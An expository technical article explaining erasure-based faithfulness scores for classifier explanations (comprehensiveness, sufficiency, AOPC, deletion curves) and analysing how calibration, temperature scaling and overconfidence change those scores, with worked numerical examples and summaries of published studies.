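# How classifier calibration affects faithfulness scores for explanations

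## What faithfulness scores and calibration measure

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which also output a probability for every class. Explanation methods mark the parts of the input that mattered to the classifier's choice, and researchers test these explanations for faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what the model relied on. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, the predictions it gives a 90% probability are right about nine times in ten. Faithfulness and calibration have largely separate literatures, but they are connected because the usual tests of faithfulness delete part of the input and measure how much the probability changes.

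### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most explanations in this literature are feature attributions. A feature attribution gives each word, pixel or other feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Showing these numbers as colours over the text or image makes a heat map. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, sort the common methods into three families. Gradient-based methods compute how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. Perturbation-based methods make larger changes to the input and record what happens to the output. Simplification-based methods, of which LIME is the usual example, fit a small, readable model to the network's behaviour around one input. Keeping only the top-scoring features turns an attribution into a rationale, the part of the input that the explanation marks as important.

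In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers repeatedly conflated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to what the model used. The confusion matters most when someone acts on the explanation. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

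Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines exclude human judgement of the explanation from tests of faithfulness, along with gold labels, the correct answers that annotators have attached to a dataset. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test that uses the correct answers tends to judge the explanation by what the model should have done.

Erasure tests can meet both conditions. If a heat map is a claim about which features the model relied on, one can check the claim by deleting those features and rerunning the model. This check assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing.

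### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

The standard formulas for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the class that the model predicts on the full input. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the input with the rationale deleted. Then

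$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed from the input, so a higher value counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a lower value counts as more faithful. Both scores use the class $j$ predicted from the full input, even if another class becomes the most probable after words are removed.

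In an example with invented probabilities, a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left smiling", and an explanation method marks "superb" and "smiling". Deleting those two words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. Keeping only those words gives 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Both are good scores for the explanation. A rival method marks "plot" and "acting". Deleting them gives 0.90 and keeping only them gives 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.37, both poor. Either score can be negative if the probability rises after the deletion. Neither score depends on whether the reviewer actually liked the film.

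The scores depend on how many words the rationale contains, and an attribution does not fix that number. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also compute an aggregate over several sizes, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and combine the drops:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

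Here $|B|$ is the number of sizes and $r_k$ contains the words up to size $k$. The sufficiency version replaces $m(x \setminus r_k)_j$ with $m(r_k)_j$. One per cent of twelve words is less than one word, so the film review example uses sizes of one, two and six words. If the drops are 0.18, 0.57 and 0.51, their plain average is 0.42. Zaman and Belinkov describe AOPC as a plain average, but the printed formula starts at $k=0$. If that term stands for an empty rationale, its drop is zero and the divisor is four, which gives 0.315. The choice does not affect which of two explanations scores higher on the same model and input, but it is worth checking before comparing scores across papers.

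DeYoung and colleagues scored three ways of ranking words, plus a random ranking, for one classifier on the benchmark's film reviews. The agreement column in the table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, computed against the words that people had marked, where higher values mean closer agreement. The other two columns show AOPC values.

| Ranking of words | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
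|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which the network computes for each word, agree best with people, so they are the most plausible, while LIME does best on both erasure scores, which measure faithfulness. The bottom row shows that deleting random words already gives this classifier a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so a score of 0.129 means little without the random score for the same model. DeYoung and colleagues include the random ranking for that reason, noting that the scores depend on the underlying model.

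The corresponding tool for images is the deletion curve, which plots the predicted class's probability against the fraction of the image removed. DeYoung and colleagues trace the idea to work by Samek and others in 2016, who ranked regions of pixels by importance, removed them in that order and measured the change in output. A faithful ranking should make the curve fall early, so a smaller area under the curve, called the deletion area, counts as better. If the probability runs 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 as a quarter of the image is removed at each step, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.40. A worse ranking, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.4, 0.1, would have an area of about 0.59.

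When the steps are evenly spaced from nothing removed to everything removed, the average height of the deletion curve equals the starting probability, $m(x)_j$, minus the AOPC comprehensiveness. Apart from how the end points are treated, deletion area and AOPC comprehensiveness can therefore be calculated from each other if $m(x)_j$ is known.

### Calibration

Calibration concerns the same probabilities but compares them with the world. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true one, and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. The model is perfectly calibrated if

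$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A classifier is overconfident at a given confidence level if its accuracy there is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties, and a classifier can have either without the other. An online review of calibration by the German organisation appliedAI gives two extreme examples. A classifier that always picks the right class, but with confidence barely above an even split between the classes, is perfectly accurate and badly underconfident. One that outputs each class's share of the population for every input is perfectly calibrated but mostly useless.

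The definition above covers only the class with the highest probability. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires that, for every class $k$, a fraction $p$ of the inputs to which the model gives class $k$ a probability of $p$ belong to that class. Multiclass calibration requires that, among inputs given the same list of class probabilities, the frequency of every class match its probability in the list. With only two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the differences between these definitions hardly matter.

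With more than two classes, the difference between top-class and class-wise calibration matters a good deal for erasure scores. Suppose a model predicts "sparrow" for a photograph, then gives 0.5 to "finch" and 0.3 to "sparrow" after the rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness uses the 0.3. Class-wise calibration covers that probability, but top-class calibration doesn't, because "sparrow" is no longer the top class.

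The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_b$ by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\right|$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 0.95 confidence and 80 are right, the only occupied bin has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. If it makes another 100 predictions at 0.60 confidence and 70 are right, that bin has a gap of 0.10 in the other direction, and the ECE for all 200 is 0.125. Because ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps, it does not distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one. The estimate also varies with the choice of bins.

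Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. A network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_k$, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before that step, so the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and a $T$ below 1 moves them further apart. If there are two classes, the two logits for each of the 100 predictions at 0.95 differ by ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, while a confidence of 0.80 needs a difference of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. Dividing the logits by $T$ ≈ 2.12 reduces the first difference to the second.

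In practice, one chooses $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy (the average negative log of the probability given to the true class) on labelled data held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this loss is convex in $1/T$, and that it has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the model gets none wrong, the fit pushes $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1, which is a risk when the held-out set is small. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one.

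### How well calibrated current classifiers are

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, but in 2017 they found that a much deeper network was poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had 4.9%. The deeper network was more accurate but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.3%.

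Guo and colleagues found that calibration error grew with network depth and width, and that it was worse with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and with weaker penalties on large weights, though they do not claim to have proved a cause. They propose that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training lowers the loss by making the network more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

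The assumption that neural classifiers are overconfident is out of date for image models, though this history explains why people still hold it. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the three newest designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ordinary inputs. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

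A language-model classifier is often a general-purpose model that receives a few labelled examples in its prompt, and its class probabilities are the probabilities of the label words. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured the calibration error of these probabilities with a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence instead of using bins. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the average error over eight tasks was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini, 20.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, averaged 12.2% over four of the tasks. Choosing examples similar to the test input lowered all four averages, to between 8.3% and 18.3%. Errors on individual tasks varied more than the averages. Phi-4-mini had an error of 46.5% on a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, while Qwen3.5-9B had 4.9%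 on detecting counterfactual statements in product reviews. More examples in the prompt generally raised accuracy but did little for calibration.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to cause part of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.384, and to 0.421 when the question came in the chat format that users normally see. These ECE values are calculated from the probabilities of all four answer options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE for the top answer alone. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language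 Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same shift towards overconfidence in every language tested.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), however, compares eight pairs of base and tuned models on 500 requests to a voice assistant and finds that calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. In two Qwen2.5 models, tuning roughly halved the ECE. The sample is small, and the study takes confidence from the probability of freely generated text, which is a rougher measure than the probabilities of fixed options. Even so, the results are enough to rule out the assumption that tuning always worsens calibration.

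Most of this evidence concerns fairly small open models. Dhar and colleagues tested only one proprietary system, citing cost and the limited access to probabilities through commercial interfaces. Among the models tested, the error runs from a few percentage points to more than forty, and its direction varies by model, so neither its size nor its direction can safely be assumed for a new classifier.

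Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each subtract one such probability from another. For any input, write $m(x)_j = f(x)_j + e(x)_j$, where $f(x)_j$ is how often class $j$ turns out to be correct among inputs that receive that probability, and $e(x)_j$ is the calibration error. If an input with parts removed keeps the label of the original, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \left[f(x)_j - f(x \setminus r)_j\right] + \left[e(x)_j - e(x \setminus r)_j\right]$$

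and sufficiency has the same form with $r$ in place of $x \setminus r$. The errors cancel only when they are equal. Suppose that reviews which the sentiment classifier rates 0.92 positive are in fact positive 80% of the time, an error of 0.12. If the 0.35 that it returned without "superb" and "smiling" is also 0.12 too high, the comprehensiveness of 0.57 matches the difference in frequencies. If the 0.35 is accurate, the frequencies differ by only 0.45, and the other 0.12 of the score is calibration error.

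## Whether a faithfulness score presupposes a calibrated model

In the film review example, the comprehensiveness of 0.57 correctly measures how far the classifier's output moved. The calibration error matters if the score is taken as the real support that "superb" and "smiling" gave to the label "positive", because 0.57 overstates that support.

### The argument for requiring calibration

The argument that the scores presuppose a calibrated model runs in four steps:

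1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each a difference between two probabilities that the classifier gives to the same class.
2. Readers take the difference as the amount of evidence for that class that disappeared with the deleted words.
3. The difference has that meaning only if both probabilities match how often the class is correct.
4. Reading the scores this way therefore requires calibration, both on the full input and on the input with words removed.

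Step 1 is true by definition for DeYoung and colleagues' scores, but a faithfulness score doesn't have to use probabilities. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight tests of faithfulness in a common notation that allows the effect of a deletion to be measured on either the predicted class's probability or its logit. There is no frequency that a fall of 2.3 in a logit should match, so the argument doesn't apply to scores computed from logits.

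Step 2 is a claim about readers. DeYoung and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a model should be less confident without the words it relied on, so a large drop implies that those words influenced the prediction. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) make the stronger claim that calibration is a "fundamental prerequisite" for reliable explanations. They study explanation methods that alter parts of the input and compute importance scores from the resulting changes in probability. If the probabilities on the altered inputs are miscalibrated, they argue, these changes do not reflect real changes in how likely the class is, and the explanation obscures which features matter. Erasure tests subtract the same kind of probabilities, so the argument also applies to them.

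Even for a calibrated classifier, "amount of evidence" is a loose description of a drop in probability. Statisticians usually measure the strength of evidence as the factor by which it changes the odds. A fall from 0.80 to 0.50 divides the odds by 4, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.69 divides them by about 44, though both are drops of 0.30. If the classifier is calibrated, the drop can be interpreted more modestly as a loss in the chance that the class is correct.

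Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because "evidence" can mean two things. A weather forecaster who is always overconfident might lower her forecast of sunshine from 90% to 60% when the wind changes. The wind moved her forecast by 30 points, whether or not the sun shines. But someone planning a picnic can use those 30 points only if her forecasts match how often the sun shines. Step 3 therefore holds for the person planning the picnic, but not for someone studying the forecaster.

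### Four uses of the score

An engineer who is debugging a classifier may only want to know how its output changes when the input changes. The probability was 0.92 with "superb" and "smiling" and 0.35 without them, and anyone with the model can confirm this without knowing the correct labels. This use doesn't require calibration, or even probabilities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines comprehensiveness as 1 if deleting the most important parts of the input changes the predicted class and 0 if it doesn't. Sufficiency is 1 if the class stays the same when only those parts remain, so a higher value is better for both. The paper averages both scores over many rationale sizes and inputs. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't change these scores. They are coarse, however, because with two classes, a fall in the predicted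 class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't affect them.

Researchers more often use the scores to rank explanation methods on one model. For a single input and a fixed rationale size, $m(x)_j$ is the same for every method, so ranking by comprehensiveness is the same as ranking by the probability left after the deletion, lowest first. Any change that preserves the order of the probabilities also preserves the ranking. For example, dividing the sentiment classifier's logits by 2 changes 0.92, 0.35 and 0.90 to 0.77, 0.42 and 0.75. The comprehensiveness of "superb" and "smiling" falls from 0.57 to 0.35, and that of "plot" and "acting" stays at 0.02, so the method that selected "superb" and "smiling" still ranks first.

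Shanklin and colleagues give a condition that also covers scores averaged over several sizes. Two versions of a score rank all explanations of an output identically if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number plus a constant, where neither number depends on the explanation. Temperature scaling does not meet this condition for probabilities because it changes some differences more than others, so averaging can put the methods in a different order. A ranking therefore needs to stay the same under temperature scaling, which an analyst can test without labels. Calibration would not settle every ranking, since Shanklin and colleagues also prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give the better score to opposite explanations of the same output.

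In one example from consumer credit, temperature scaling does not change the ranking. Lenders in the United States who refuse an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing these reasons. It groups the model's features into factors such as credit history, divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same $T$, which also divides every share by $T$, so the applicant receives the same reasons even if the default probabilities are poorly calibrated.

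Comparing scores between models or datasets is harder, since two models can produce different scores for equally faithful explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that take four on/off features. With all four switched on, both models output 1.0. One model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Because the models are linear, their weights are a perfectly faithful explanation. Deleting features from the largest weight down lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's drops average 0.90. The second model gets the better score because it relies on fewer features, and calibration does not contribute to the difference.

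Trained networks differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the best possible word rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Even so, eleven studies they found at leading machine learning venues compare such scores across models.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) took rationales, words that people had marked in six datasets, and scored them on four kinds of classifier. In five of the six datasets, the rationales preserved the prediction less well for RoBERTa, generally the most accurate of the four, than for logistic regression or a random forest. Every classifier was given the same rationales, so the difference came from the classifiers. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one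 pass through the training data, but both faithfulness scores kept fluctuating as training continued.

Comparing faithfulness scores across models requires a common scale. Calibration provides a common unit, because a percentage point of predicted probability then corresponds to a percentage point of observed frequency in every model, but it does not give the models the same range. Some studies normalise the scores instead. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random rationale on the same model, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) also uses normalised scores to make models comparable.

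The most ambitious use is to read a drop of 0.3 as a 30-point loss in the chance of being right. This requires calibrated probabilities on both the full and the erased input. Even then the reading needs care because, as Decker and colleagues stress, calibration is a property of groups and nobody can check it for a single input. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 reviews a 0.92 probability of being positive, and 92 of them are. If someone deletes the rationales, 92 are still positive, since the deletion doesn't change what the reviewers thought. If the shortened reviews now receive a probability of 0.35, that is the frequency of positives among all shortened reviews with that score, not just these 100. Many of the others had a different prediction before the deletion. The 57-point loss therefore applies to someone who sees only the shortened text and not the original prediction.

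Carton and colleagues provide some evidence that the average drop in a model's predicted probability does not show how its accuracy changes. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, counting any rise as no drop. RoBERTa scored 0.77 on e-SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.85 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, so the average drops were 0.23 and 0.15. When the classifier saw only the rationale, its accuracy fell markedly on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC, despite the average drop of 0.15. The rise does not by itself prove miscalibration, because accuracy counts whichever class the model now predicts, while the score uses the probability of the class it predicted originally. If a shorter text moves the model from a wrong class to the right one, the original class loses probability and accuracy goes up.

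### The objection that calibration concerns the world

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its predictions. Calibration is the match between the model's predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. Critics of the calibration requirement can therefore argue that the two are unrelated, and that a badly calibrated model can have a perfectly faithful explanation.

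An explanation can be faithful even if the classifier is poorly calibrated. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word to get the log-odds, so a list of the weights is an exact account of how it reached its answer. If someone multiplies every weight by ten, the classifier picks the same classes with far too much confidence, but the list of new weights is still an exact account. Calibration also depends on where the classifier is used. If a company moves a sentiment classifier from a site where most reviews are positive to one where most are negative, the classifier may become badly calibrated. It will still process any given review exactly as before, and both erasure scores for that review will be the same. A change in the mix of reviews should not make the explanation for one review less faithful.

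The objection is also methodological, because measuring calibration requires correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines keep out of tests of faithfulness. The rules on credit refusals also support the objection. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires a lender to report the factors it actually scored. A lender whose model overstates the risk of default still has to report the factors behind that overstated risk. Decker and colleagues accept part of the objection, warning that arbitrary changes to the probabilities might distort the behaviour one wants to explain.

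The objection refutes any claim that an explanation of a miscalibrated model can't be faithful. The reply is that calibration was only ever a condition on how people interpret the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and that a rationale doesn't specify which claim it makes. It may mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which. Some purposes also concern the world outside the model. A doctor who wants to know whether a program based its diagnosis on relevant symptoms needs only a faithful explanation. But if a test result turns out to be void and the doctor asks how likely the diagnosis is without it, the answer depends on calibrated probabilities.

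The reply justifies requiring calibration when an analyst reads the drop as a change in the chance of being right, or compares models using frequency as the common scale. It doesn't justify requiring calibration to record how the output changes or to rank methods on one model. "Fundamental prerequisite" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it makes sense for part of what Decker and colleagues study, because they define a feature's global importance by how much it improves the model's predictions of the true labels.

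Researchers have had a similar dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither of the two main ways to handle missing features is better in general. The choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data, and one works better in their credit risk example while the other works better in their biology example. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the trade-off as one between querying the model on combinations of features that may be implausible and filling in missing features from realistic data, which introduces errors in estimating what is realistic. Settling this dispute would not settle the one over calibration, because it concerns which inputs to give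 the model, whereas calibration concerns how to interpret the outputs.

### Stated confidence and helpful explanations

A study of language models that explain their own answers gives some empirical support for keeping the two relations apart. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no style questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then guessed how each model would answer a closely related question, once without its explanation and once with it. In most datasets, the related question was about a real case that differed from the original in at most two features. The simulatability gain is how much seeing the explanation improved the accuracy of these guesses.

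The models also had to state their confidence as high, medium or low. Pooled over all models and observers, the results were:

| Stated confidence | Model's answers correct | Observers correct without explanation | Observers correct with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 |
| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 |
| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 |

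Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since the low-confidence answers were correct most often. It did correspond to how much the explanation helped observers, who improved least on the low-confidence answers even though they had the most room to improve there.

The pattern is weaker than it appears in the pooled figures. Only about 2% of cases had low confidence, and their unusual accuracy may partly reflect which models and questions produced them. Gains were larger at high confidence than at medium confidence in all the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models. For Claude Opus 4.5, they were 16.8 and 8.9 points. Results for small open models were mixed, and Qwen3-8B reversed the order, with gains of 9.2 points at high confidence and 11.7 at medium. Mayne and colleagues describe these as initial experiments, and the correlation doesn't show why confidence and gains are related.

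The simulatability results support the objection, because they show that a model's confidence can be miscalibrated while its explanations still reveal how it behaves. They are not evidence about whether miscalibration distorts comprehensiveness or sufficiency, since the simulatability gain is not an erasure score. Computing it doesn't involve deleting part of an input or subtracting one class probability from another, and a model's stated confidence is different from the probability it gives to a class.

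### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration alone does not make the scores informative either. Suppose that 60% of film reviews are positive and a classifier ignores the words and gives every review a 0.60 probability of being positive. It is perfectly calibrated, even when words are erased, because 60% of the reviews are still positive. For any rationale, the probability is 0.60 on the full review, on the review without the rationale and on the rationale alone, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0.

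A comprehensiveness of 0 is the worst result short of a negative one, while a sufficiency of 0 looks ideal. Both scores are correct, because the output didn't change, but the rationale deserves no credit for the sufficiency. Keeping only "superb" and "smiling" preserves the prediction perfectly, but so does keeping only "the" and "but", or no words at all. Averaging over rationale sizes doesn't help, since the deletion curve is flat at 0.60 for every ranking of the words.

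Real classifiers can come close to this for one of their classes. Carton and colleagues used a model to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it predicted "no attack" even for an empty input. For a friendly comment that ended "have a good one", an empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 on their scale, where 1 is best, and a comprehensiveness of 0. DeYoung and colleagues also report scores near zero for weak classifiers. For one, on a task about the findings of clinical trials, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention weights, 0.006 for LIME and −0.001 for random words. Such a classifier need not be calibrated, but an erasure test has almost as little to measure.

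The base-rate classifier shows why calibration should be kept separate from three quantities that people confuse with it: accuracy, average confidence, and how far the predictions spread from the base rate. Suppose the reviews fall into two equal groups, one 90% positive and the other 30% positive, so 60% are positive overall, as before. The table compares the base-rate classifier with three invented classifiers that can tell the groups apart.

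| Classifier | Probability of "positive" in each group | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average distance from 0.60 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 and 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 0.90 and 0.30 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.03 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Mismatched | 0.70 and 0.10 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The base-rate and informative classifiers are both perfectly calibrated, although they differ in everything else. The informative and mismatched classifiers have the same accuracy, average confidence and spread, but the mismatched one is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.70 and only 70% when its confidence is 0.90. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would not reveal this miscalibration.

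The spread matters most for the size of an erasure score. If a classifier returns 0.60 for an empty review, deleting every word lowers the predicted class's probability to that class's base rate. The average drop is 0 for the base-rate classifier and 0.30 for the informative one, so two calibrated classifiers can still have very different scores. For the three classifiers that separate the groups, the actual frequency of the predicted class is 0.30 above its base rate in both groups (90% against 60% for "positive", and 70% against 40% for "negative"). The overconfident classifier's average drop of 0.48 overstates this difference by 0.18. The mismatched classifier's average drop is correct at 0.30, but only because its drops of 0.10 for positive predictions and 0.50 for negative ones average out.

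## How overconfidence and underconfidence change the scores

Deleting every word of an input makes an overconfident classifier's predicted probability drop too much on average, because its probabilities lie too far from the base rate. Most erasure tests delete only part of the input, and the drop can then be too large or too small, depending on the classifier's initial confidence and how much the deletion changed it.

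### Drops near certainty and drops across the boundary

With two classes, the softmax formula becomes simple enough to work out the distortion by hand. Let $z_1$ be the logit of the predicted class, $z_2$ the logit of the other class, and $z = z_1 - z_2$ the lead of the predicted class. At temperature $T$, the probability of the predicted class is

$$\frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}} = \sigma(z/T)$$

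The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, the decision boundary, where the classifier switches to the other class. If a deletion changes the lead from $z$ to $z'$, the probability drops by $\sigma(z/T) - \sigma(z'/T)$. This drop is the comprehensiveness if $z'$ comes from the input without the rationale, and the sufficiency if $z'$ comes from the rationale alone.

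Suppose a classifier is overconfident, and dividing its logits by 3 would calibrate it both on full inputs and on inputs with words removed. A single divisor may not calibrate a real classifier on both. All the leads in the table are invented, and the drops are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

| Lead before and after | Raw probability ($T=1$) | Raw drop | Calibrated probability ($T=3$) | Calibrated drop |
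|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 | 0.998 to 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.881 to 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.998 to 0.881 | 0.117 | 0.881 to 0.661 | 0.220 |
| 6 to −2 | 0.998 to 0.119 | 0.878 | 0.881 to 0.339 | 0.542 |
| 1 to −1 | 0.731 to 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.583 to 0.417 | 0.165 |

When a deletion reduces the lead from 6 to 2, the raw probability falls by only 0.117, about half the calibrated drop. When a deletion reduces the lead from 1 to −1, a change half as large, the raw probability falls by 0.462, nearly three times the calibrated drop. The second deletion therefore has about four times the effect of the first according to the raw scores, but a smaller effect according to the calibrated scores.

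The slope of the curve explains both errors. A small change in $z$ changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)/T$ times as much. For the raw classifier, this slope is 0.25 at the decision boundary and only 0.0025 at a lead of 6, where the curve is almost flat, or saturated. Dividing the logits by 3 lowers the slope at the boundary to 0.083 but raises it to 0.035 at a lead of 6. The two slopes are equal at a lead of about 2.5, where the raw probability is 0.92. The raw classifier therefore understates the effect of small changes when its probability is above 0.92 and overstates it when its probability is between 0.50 and 0.92.

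A large deletion can pass through both regions. For an input that starts at a lead of 6, the raw drop is too small if the deletion leaves a lead above roughly 0.75, and too large if it leaves less. That threshold corresponds to a raw probability of 0.68, so the drop goes from too small to too large slightly before the input reaches the decision boundary.

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the factor $1/T$ to test the calibration of two-class predictions. If the fitted factor was between 0 and 1, as it is for an overconfident classifier, he concluded that the probabilities "vary too much". This describes variation across a whole dataset, but the same classifier's probabilities vary too little when someone deletes words from an input on which it is nearly certain.

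### Why both scores can fall together

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as good, so when saturation shrinks both scores, the comprehensiveness looks worse and the sufficiency looks better. Suppose deleting the rationale lowers the lead from 6 to 2, and keeping only the rationale lowers it from 6 to 3. The overconfident classifier gives a comprehensiveness of 0.117 and a sufficiency of 0.045, while the calibrated values are 0.220 and 0.150.

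An analyst could easily mistake this pattern for redundancy, where words outside the rationale repeat the same evidence. Carton and colleagues give a real example of redundancy, a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator marked. On their scale, where 1 is the best value for both scores, the marked attack had a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001. Comprehensiveness was low because the classifier could still detect an attack from the one the annotator had missed.

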